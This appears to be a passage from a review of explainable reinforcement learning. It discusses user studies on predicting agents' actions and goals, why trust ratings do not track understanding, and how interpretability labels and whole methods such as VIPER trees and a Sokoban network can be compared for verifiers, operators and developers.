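Prediction scores are hard to interpret without a baseline for guessing. In cart-pole, random guessing is right about half of the time. One of the Ms. Pac-Man agents in the ReShap study always took the same action, so a participant could have predicted it perfectly without reading anything. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) point out in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that the explanation also cannot mention the agent's next action, because that would give away the answer, although some users may need this information.

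### Following a policy on the page

In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Silva, Killian and colleagues gave 15 people three policies for cart-pole: a decision tree, a decision list (a tree in which every "yes" leads straight to an action) and a neural network. For each policy, participants received five states, traced the calculation and said what the agent would do. They then rated how usable and interpretable the policy was. To spare participants frustration, the researchers simplified the network by allowing each weight only two values and removing the activation functions, the steps between layers that make a network more than a weighted sum.

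Participants still rated the tree and the list significantly higher than the network and finished them significantly faster. In each comparison, p was below 0.0001, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the policies were equal. The effects were large. The type of policy accounted for about 58% of the variation in ratings that remained after allowing for differences between participants. The statistic for completion times was 26, and it would have been 30 if all 15 people had ranked the three policies in the same order by speed. When participants saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have abandoned the task.

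However, Silva and colleagues do not report how many predictions were right. A participant who misread the tree but answered quickly would have counted in the tree's favour. The study is good evidence that small trees and lists take people less time and annoy them less than even a simplified network, but it does not show whether people predict the right action more often.

Qian and Zhao recorded both accuracy and time in their study of a Ms. Pac-Man policy. But they tested only a decision tree, which they chose because it performed well and had the clearest rules, so they could not compare it with other forms of policy.

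### Predicting an agent from earlier explanations

Most experiments use neural networks and give participants explanations instead of the policy itself. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) compared two kinds of explanation in a simple strategy game. At each decision, the agent had to attack one of four quarters of a map. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its allies. Saliency maps highlighted the features of the game map that most affected the agent's Q-values, which are its estimates of future reward. Bar charts split the Q-values into six kinds of reward, such as damage to an enemy fort.

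The 124 participants had no background in AI. One group saw the maps, one saw the charts, one saw both and a control group saw neither. In a session of up to two hours, they predicted 14 of the agent's decisions. They saw the explanation for each decision only after predicting it, so they could use only what they had learned from earlier decisions. At the end, they wrote descriptions of how the agent worked, and the researchers scored the descriptions against a list of correct concepts.

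Participants who saw both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than the control group (p = 0.005). This difference accounts for about 12% of the variation in the two groups' scores. Across all four groups, seeing the charts accounts for about 5% of the variation (p = 0.012), and seeing the maps accounts for about 2%, which was not significant (p = 0.086).

The charts also revealed a fault in the agent. It predicted large penalties for harming allies even when it was attacking an enemy, although once trained it attacked allies only when it had no other option. The fault came from the training algorithm, Sarsa, which estimates values based on how the agent behaves during training, including the random actions it tries, some of which had hit allies. Only eight participants noticed the fault, and all eight had seen the charts.

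Better descriptions did not consistently lead to better predictions. Accuracy varied greatly between decisions, and no group improved over the session. In two decisions where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than random guessing. In four easy decisions, at least 75% of the control group, which saw no explanations, predicted correctly. In three others, people with both explanations did worst and the control group did best, apparently because some participants tried to consider everything they had seen. At every decision, using both explanations added more time than the sum of what each added on its own. The group with both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

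*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) also suggests that reward charts are more useful than saliency maps. It combined reward charts with short clips of an agent's behaviour and found that the charts contributed substantially to people's understanding. An earlier study had found that saliency maps added little to such clips.

### Causal explanations

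In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019), Madumal, Miller and colleagues tested explanations that follow a chain of causes from an action to a goal. A person draws a graph of which quantities affect which others, and through which actions. During training, the method estimates the strength of each connection. Users can then ask why the agent took one action or did not take another. In the strategy game StarCraft II, the answer to "Why not build barracks?" might be that building more supply depots is more desirable, because the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

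The experiment had four groups of 30 people. Everyone watched five clips of a simplified version of the game, in which the agent had four actions, and three of the groups could ask for explanations. They all then watched eight new clips and chose what the agent would do next. A correct answer earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong answer earned 0, for a maximum of 16.

| Explanation | Average score | Difference from no explanation | p |
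|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 | 2.4 | 0.006 |
| Causal, with more detail | 10.20 | 1.7 | 0.097 |
| List of relevant variables | 8.97 | 0.4 | 0.930 |
| None | 8.53 | | |

Judging by the reported confidence interval, the top and bottom rows differ by a little under 0.9 standard deviations. That is usually considered a large effect, but it is modest in practical terms. Someone who always answered "I don't know" would have scored 8, so the people without explanations had learned very little from watching. When Madumal and colleagues gave no points for "I don't know", people with causal explanations scored the equivalent of about 5.5 correct answers out of eight, compared with 4.2 for people without any explanation.

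Adding detail to the causal explanations did not improve predictions. Participants with more self-rated experience of StarCraft II did not predict better either, possibly because the simplified game differed from the real one. Participants did slightly worse when they had to combine parts of several earlier explanations than when the new clip matched one of them. The method also requires a person to supply the graph, so it cannot be applied to an agent whose designers do not know how the important quantities are related.

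### Explaining what the agent avoids

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, trained an extra network alongside an agent for each source of reward. Each network estimates how strongly its reward influences each state, so a program can compare the agent's route with the one a user expected. A typical explanation was that going down would take the agent near dangerous blue obstacles and going up felt safer.

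In the experiment, 81 people predicted whether an agent would go up or down to reach a green square. Some coloured shapes on the way were dangerous, but participants did not know which. The program made everyone's first prediction wrong by choosing the dangerous shapes only after participants had answered. Participants then saw the correct answer, with or without an explanation, and made two more predictions under the same rules.

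| Explanation | Both predictions right |
|---|---|
| Dangers and goals along each route | 18 of 21 (85.7%) |
| Average Q-value of each route | 14 of 21 (66.7%) |
| Heat map of state values | 12 of 19 (63.2%) |
| None | 11 of 20 (55.0%) |

The difference between the first and last rows was significant, but the new explanations were not significantly better than the Q-values or the heat map. With about 20 people in each group, the study could have missed a real difference of this size. The task was also unusually easy to explain, because once participants had read that blue shapes were dangerous, they had the one fact they needed for the remaining rounds. The result shows that a relevant fact in plain words is useful, but it gives little idea of how well such explanations would work for an agent with dozens of considerations. Alabdulkarim and colleagues also applied the method to Crafter, which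 has many more kinds of reward, but there they checked only by computer whether the additional networks matched the agent's values.

### From the next action to the goal

Since people can predict single actions without knowing where those actions lead, Gyevnar and Towers recommend several other tasks. Participants can identify the agent's overall goal, predict its next sub-goal, or find a change to the state that would make it act differently. Each task has drawbacks. To test goal recognition, researchers have to train a separate agent for each goal, and there is no agreed definition of a sub-goal.

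Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, carried out the first of these tests. They trained four agents on Ms. Pac-Man, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life as fast as possible. For each question, 100 participants saw a state and an explanation from one of the agents, then tried to identify which of the four goals that agent had. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

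| Explanation | Correct goals |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action in words | 28.7% |
| Saliency map for the next action | 22.5% |

The two explanations that covered future behaviour did better than the two that covered a single action. But the reward forecast did well only for the agent that tried to lose a life (50.5% correct), which participants could recognise from a minus sign because no other agent had negative rewards. For the other three goals, their accuracy was close to chance. With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four agents. Participants seem to have had definite ideas about what each map meant, but these did not match how the networks used the image.

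The most successful explanation revealed the least about how the agent works. People may learn more about an agent's goal from watching more of its play than from an analysis of one decision, and watching requires no transparency.

### Teams of agents

Questions about a whole episode are harder when several agents act independently. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, summarised such episodes as diagrams of tasks. Each task is labelled with the agents that complete it, and arrows show which tasks must come first. If no arrows connect two tasks, their order is uncertain. In the experiment, participants received this information as a table of assignments and a list of rules about order.

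Twenty people answered questions about a team of robots, such as whether one task always had to come before another. They got 4.25 out of 6 right on average with the new summaries and 3.1 with a separate graph for each robot. The difference was 0.96 standard deviations, a large effect. The separate graphs also showed each robot's most likely sequence of tasks, which could mislead people about what the robots were most likely to do together.

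In a second experiment, 21 people used written explanations to answer questions about when robots would do a task, why they had not done it and what would come next. The new explanations distinguished conditions that must hold from conditions that may hold. For example, two robots can complete task C only after task A, and may also need task B. The improvements over the older method were between 2.16 and 2.96 standard deviations, far larger than in any other experiment. One reason is that the older method analysed each robot separately and could omit conditions the robots shared, so some participants probably lacked information they needed.

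These questions come closer to testing a long episode than next-action prediction does, but participants could answer many of them by reading the summary correctly. The summaries came from recorded runs, so a person who understood them perfectly could still be surprised by what the robots did in a situation absent from those runs.

### Does trust track correct prediction?

Researchers often ask participants how well they understand an agent or how much they trust it. Gyevnar and Towers object that such ratings measure people's opinions of an explanation, which may differ from its practical value, and the experiments largely support this objection.

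In the StarCraft II study, causal explanations improved participants' predictions, but participants did not rate their own understanding significantly higher, and none of the four measures of trust differed significantly. The new team summaries improved people's answers by a wide margin, but people rated the summaries higher only for completeness, even though researchers had already told them their scores. In the experiment with the dangerous shapes, the explanations that led to the best predictions also received the highest average ratings on everything except trust.

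The Ms. Pac-Man study compared confidence with accuracy question by question. When participants had a video, they were more often right when they felt more confident, but when they had a description of the next action, they were more often wrong when they felt more confident. For every type of explanation, participants' ratings of how easy the task was and how well they understood the explanation did not correlate with their accuracy. Researchers who rely on these ratings can therefore rank two explanations in the wrong order, and they cannot tell from the ratings when an explanation has made people overconfident.

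There are exceptions. In the study by Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 88.9% of the participants who found their explanations useful made both predictions correctly. In the second experiment with robot teams, the answers and all seven ratings improved. The explanations in these tasks were short and contained the necessary facts, which may have made it easier for people to tell whether they had understood.

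Trust is also a poor measure of understanding because it should depend on how good the agent is. Madumal and colleagues suggest that their agent may not have been a trustworthy player. Someone who discovers that an agent relies on the wrong object, as the Pong agent did when it followed its opponent's paddle, understands the agent better and should trust it less. A better test would include both good and faulty agents and measure whether people trust the right ones.

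### Experts, large policies and meaning

Most participants were students or people recruited online, and few studies have used experts. In *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026), eight people with at least seven years' experience of strategy games predicted what would happen a few steps later in MicroRTS. All eight answers were right when participants had a graph of how the numbers of different units affected one another, compared with four of eight when they had a list of how much each feature mattered and access to earlier states.

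If the two methods were equally good and the answers independent, chance would produce a gap this large about 8% of the time. The researchers call the study exploratory. One expert read a pair of arrows as a contradiction until the experimenter explained that they showed a trade-off between two kinds of unit, so even experienced players may need help with a graph that has only a few nodes. The participants were experts in the game, whereas people responsible for an agent in a hospital or a power station have more time to learn its policy and more reason to check it.

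The experiments also provide little evidence about large policies. Silva and colleagues compared different forms of policy but did not vary their size, and when their participants reacted to the full network, they were giving an opinion about a task they had never attempted. Virgolin and colleagues tested formulas of different lengths, and Sanneman and colleagues tested rewards with different amounts of detail, but neither study used policies. To find where simulatability ends, researchers could give people trees with 7, 31 and 127 questions and measure how accuracy and time change. They could ask people to work out single actions and to describe the whole policy, since a larger tree may make working out an action only slightly slower but describing the policy much harder.

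None of these studies tests decomposability separately, because people can trace a tree without knowing what its inputs mean. The closest is a study of teaching in which the policy's parts have names that people can use. In *InterPReT*, Zhu, Oh and Simmons (2026) asked 34 people, most with little or no experience of developing AI, to train a simulated racing car. One group could only demonstrate how to drive, while the other could also give instructions such as "slow down before turns". A language model turned these instructions into a policy built from quantities such as a target speed, along with a summary in English.

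The second group trained more robust policies and did not find the system harder to use. But these participants could give instructions as well as read the summary, so the result does not show how much understanding the policy's parts helped them. No participant had to predict what the car would do, either. A direct test would give two groups the same tree, one with named inputs and one with numbered inputs, and ask both to trace single actions and to find and repair a deliberate fault. If both groups traced actions equally well but only the group with named inputs could repair the fault, the difference would measure what decomposability adds to simulatability.

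## How can whole methods be compared?

Most proxies and user studies compare policies or explanations of them. To choose between whole methods, a person also has to consider the inputs, the reward, the environment model and the training. Glanois and colleagues made the most extensive attempt to apply Lipton's definitions to whole methods, using tables to classify published methods with labels such as "simulatable", "decomposable" and "partially decomposable".

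### How consistent the labels are

In the table of environment models, only the decision trees of Degris, Sigaud and Wuillemin are simulatable. Rule sets, graphical models and physics engines are decomposable, and neural networks that predict how objects move are partially decomposable. In the table of methods that train a readable policy directly, decision trees are simulatable, while formulas, logic rules and programs are decomposable.

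These labels depend on a model's form, not its size, although Glanois and colleagues agree with Lipton that no class of models is simulatable in itself. One of the "decomposable" methods estimates Q-values with formulas that contain at most six operators, constants and variables in total. Anyone could evaluate such a formula in under a minute, so it is simulatable too. Another method with the same label uses formulas nested up to five levels deep, with around 30 variables to choose from. Decision-tree policies are labelled simulatable at any depth.

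Trees also get different labels in different tables. In the 2024 journal version of the survey, Glanois and colleagues call tree policies simulatable, the reward trees of Bewley and Lecue decomposable, and another method's deep reward trees partially decomposable. The trees may differ in size, but the tables don't include sizes.

In their survey, Glanois and colleagues give the environment model of Degris and colleagues two different labels. The text describes the method as having a simulatable reward model and a decomposable environment model, but the table lists the environment model as simulatable. The journal version changed other entries but kept this inconsistency.

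Both labels could be true if every simulatable model were also decomposable. The text doesn't seem to use the words that way, because it gives the reward and the environment model different labels in one sentence. The assumption that simulatable models are decomposable does appear in a footnote about the methods in another table, with the caveat that those methods are simulatable only in small domains.

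The condition about small domains suggests a better explanation. The coffee robot has six variables and four actions, so its model needs six trees for each action, or 24 in total, which a person could read in an afternoon. With 100 variables and ten actions, there would be 1,000 trees. Each could still be short and meaningful, but nobody could work through the whole model. The same algorithm would produce a simulatable model for the first task but only a decomposable one for the second, so these labels describe a method together with a task.

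The journal version adds that interpretability is usually a matter of degree, with black boxes at one end and structured programs at the other. Labels such as "weak" and "weak partial decomposability" fit this view, but Glanois and colleagues give no rule for assigning them. One method that finds moving objects in video had no label in 2021 but was labelled "weak" in 2024. Glanois and colleagues also list the lack of a good metric for deciding which of two models is more interpretable as an open problem. The labels are best read as expert judgements.

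### Sorting methods without ranking them

Other surveys sort methods by what they explain. Three of them include VIPER, which distils a network into a decision tree, and each puts it in a different kind of category. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Milani and colleagues, covers 49 papers. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Qing, Liu and colleagues, proposes a different scheme. Saulières's survey (2025), which has the same title as Milani's, covers more than 250 papers.

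| Survey | Categories | Category of VIPER |
|---|---|---|
| Milani and colleagues | features behind a single action; training and the decision process; long-term behaviour | features behind a single action |
| Qing and colleagues | agent model; reward; state; task | agent model |
| Saulières | policy; sequence of steps; single action | policy |

Milani and colleagues chose their category because a tree shows which features led to an action. Saulières acknowledges that a tree explains single actions, but considers the readable policy the main result. Both descriptions are correct, and they correspond to Lipton's two subtypes of simulatability, which concern the work needed for one output and the size of the whole model.

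Qing and colleagues object that Milani and colleagues' categories overlap. For example, policies written as programs are in the category for single actions, although they also show how the agent pursues a long-term goal. Qing and colleagues try to avoid this overlap by assigning each method to one category according to its main purpose. That makes methods easier to find, but none of these schemes can rank methods, because an explanation of a reward is neither better nor worse than an explanation of a policy. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning (XRL)* (Bekkemoen, 2024) also aims to help readers find methods, specifically those that answer the questions of particular stakeholders.

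Qing and colleagues come closer to a comparison by listing how researchers evaluated each method. Their table of agents with readable models covers 21 papers. All 21 reported the agent's reward and described an example of what the model looked like, and 18 did nothing else that Qing and colleagues count as evaluation. Only one tested whether people could predict the agent's behavior. Qing and colleagues regard a described example as an informal measure, since it produces no number that can be compared across methods.

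Their list of measures doesn't include size, so it omits Custode and Iacca's complexity scores, and the entry for that work mentions only reward and description. The formula for people's predictions is unsuitable for many agents because it averages the squared difference between the predicted and actual action. If the actions are numbered and the agent takes action 7, a guess of 6 counts as an error of 1 and a guess of 1 as an error of 36, even though both guesses are simply wrong. The share of correct predictions would be a better measure.

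### Five methods side by side

Comparing methods component by component shows more than giving each method a single label. The table below applies the three definitions to five agents from earlier sections. Each cell gives the definition that the component meets, the component's size where that matters, and the evidence, which can be someone's judgement, a proxy such as the number of questions, or a test with people. "Causal test" means that researchers changed the component and observed how the agent's behaviour changed.

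| Method | Inputs | Reward | Environment model | Policy | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled tree (VIPER, simplified Pong) | decomposable; positions and speeds; judgement | simulatable; short rule; judgement | none | simulatable and decomposable; 15 questions; proxy | not transparent; network, then heuristic copying; judgement |
| Concept-bottleneck agent (Atari Pong) | decomposable; five objects and their relations; judgement and causal test | simulatable; points won and lost; judgement | none | decomposable, and simulatable for one action; one path through a tree; judgement | not transparent; network, then distillation; judgement |
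| Factored-model learner (coffee robot) | decomposable; six yes-or-no variables; judgement | simulatable; at most 64 states; judgement | simulatable in small domains, otherwise decomposable; six trees per action; judgement | simulatable once planning is finished; at most 64 states; judgement | partly transparent; one statistical test per question; judgement |
| Tree over unnamed features (Ms. Pac-Man) | not decomposable; 16 numbers; judgement | simulatable; the game's scoring rules; judgement | none | simulatable but not decomposable; three questions per path in the printed tree; people, though probably with an older tree | not transparent; network, then tree fitting; judgement |
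| Sokoban network | decomposable; 10-by-10 board; judgement | simulatable; short rule; judgement | none built in, but the network has learned where moves lead; causal test | partly decomposable; 75 of 96 channels labelled; judgement and causal tests | not transparent; similar channels in four other networks; judgement |

People wrote the rewards for all five methods, so the reward column does not distinguish them. It would matter in a comparison that included language models trained with learned reward models. Only one of the 25 cells is based on a test with people, and that test probably used a different tree.

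Each row describes one agent on one task, and the row could change on another task. For example, VIPER's tree is tiny in cart-pole but has thousands of nodes in half-cheetah. If the concept-bottleneck agent used a camera instead of the console's memory, its row would also need to include the network that detects the objects.

### When one method outranks another

One method outranks another if it is at least as good in every column and better in at least one. This is a partial order, because it leaves some pairs of methods unranked.

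If only the definitions count, the distilled tree outranks the tree over unnamed features because its inputs have meanings and its policy is decomposable as well as simulatable. The two methods are equal in the other three columns. If size counts too, the distilled tree no longer ranks higher. It has 15 questions, while the printed Ms. Pac-Man tree has at most three on each path and therefore at most seven in total.

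Even on the definitions alone, ranking the tree over unnamed features against the Sokoban network requires deciding whether simulatability or decomposability matters more. The tree's policy is simulatable but not decomposable. The network has better inputs and a partly decomposable policy, but that policy is far from simulatable.

A total score would hide that decision. Suppose a component scores 2 if it meets a definition, 1 if it partly meets one and 0 if it meets none. The tree then scores 0 for inputs and 2 for its policy, while the network scores 2 and 1. If the policy has a weight of w and the inputs have a weight of 1 − w, the totals are

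tree: 0 × (1 − w) + 2w = 2w

network: 2 × (1 − w) + 1 × w = 2 − w

The tree ranks higher than the network if w is above 2/3 and lower if w is below 2/3. The scores also treat simulatability and decomposability as equally valuable, which nothing in the definitions supports.

An empty cell, where a method lacks a component, also makes comparison difficult. The factored-model learner has an environment model that people can read, and the concept-bottleneck agent has none. Someone who wants as little as possible to read would prefer the concept-bottleneck agent, but someone who wants to know what the agent expects to happen would prefer the factored-model learner.

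When methods are compared on several columns, many pairs can't be ranked. If two methods never tied and their results in the five columns were independent, one would be better in all five only 2 × (1/2)⁵ ≈ 6% of the time. Real methods often tie and their columns are related, so more than 6% of pairs can be ranked. But adding a column for what the agent can do would remove many of these rankings. The factored-model learner scores very well in the table, largely because its example has only six variables, while the Sokoban network solves puzzles that a single wrong push can make unsolvable.

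### What a verifier, an operator and a developer need

Choosing a purpose can settle how the methods rank, because the purpose determines which columns matter. Glanois and colleagues distinguish ethical, legal, operational and usability reasons for wanting an agent to be understandable, and suggest designing separate metrics for such goals. They also note that a model may be clear to its designer but not to an end user or a legislator, though their own labels mostly take the designer's point of view.

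A verifier has to establish that an agent is safe before anyone uses it. This requires accurate rules for the environment and a policy that a computer can analyse, but the training history hardly matters. Saulières lists three properties that researchers have checked with VIPER's trees. Stability means the agent eventually reaches its goal and stays there. Robustness means it takes the same action in nearby states. Correctness depends on the task. In Pong, for example, it can mean never losing a game.

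The distilled tree is the best of the five for verification, because its designers proved that, with a small correction, it never loses. The factored-model learner also has a readable policy, but a proof based on its learned environment model would hold in the real environment only if that model were correct. The Sokoban network is the hardest to verify because its policy is by far the largest.

Verification also needs meaningful feature names, because the property being proved has to mean something. In the Ms. Pac-Man state from the earlier section, the values on the path through the printed tree differ from their thresholds by 6.00, 1.97 and 8.37. The tree would therefore choose the same action if no feature changed by more than about 1.9. This robustness claim is correct, but nobody knows whether a change of 1.9 in feature 7 corresponds to one pixel or to a ghost on the other side of the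 maze. A verifier could not express the requirement "keep away from ghosts" in terms of these features.

An operator watches an agent and has to decide when to intervene. Glanois and colleagues point out that researchers often neglect how much time the recipient of an explanation has. An operator may have only seconds, so even a simulatable policy is of little use if it takes a minute to work through. The operator also needs to know where the agent is heading, which may not be clear from a single action.

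For this purpose, the Sokoban network could be better than the distilled tree. A computer can display the network's plan as arrows on the board, showing where each box will go over the next several moves. The tree gives only the next action, so the operator would have to work out the rest. The network's plans are sometimes wrong or change suddenly, and no study has tested whether people make better decisions with the arrows. Still, a network nobody can simulate may suit an operator. The tree over unnamed features is the worst choice, because an operator can't estimate its inputs by looking at the screen.

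For a developer who wants to find and repair the cause of a fault, decomposability matters more than simulatability, and training matters as well. The concept-bottleneck agent does well because its designers could stop it from following the enemy's paddle by deleting one object and retraining it. Researchers extended the Sokoban network's plans by increasing the weights that maintain its memory. With the factored-model learner, a developer could trace a bad prediction back to the counts behind it and see, for instance, that a question about rain depended on only a few trips. The tree over unnamed features doesn't help a developer in any of these ways.

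### From a purpose to a ranking

Even when the purpose is fixed, researchers need a common way to compare methods. Milani and colleagues propose two kinds of benchmark. One would compare explanations of the same type, such as decision-tree policies, in the same environments and with the same metrics. At least some of these environments should be simple enough for a tree to represent the best policy, so that a poor result reveals a weakness in the method. The four-square world would qualify, because a tree with one test solves it.

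The other kind of benchmark would fix a task, allow any type of explanation, and score how well people understand the agent and predict what it will do. It could compare the distilled tree with the Sokoban network's arrows if both agents played the same game. Both kinds would need tests with people, which are still uncommon. Of the 49 papers that Milani and colleagues reviewed, only 12 included a user study, and some of those measured whether people thought an explanation was useful without testing whether it helped them.
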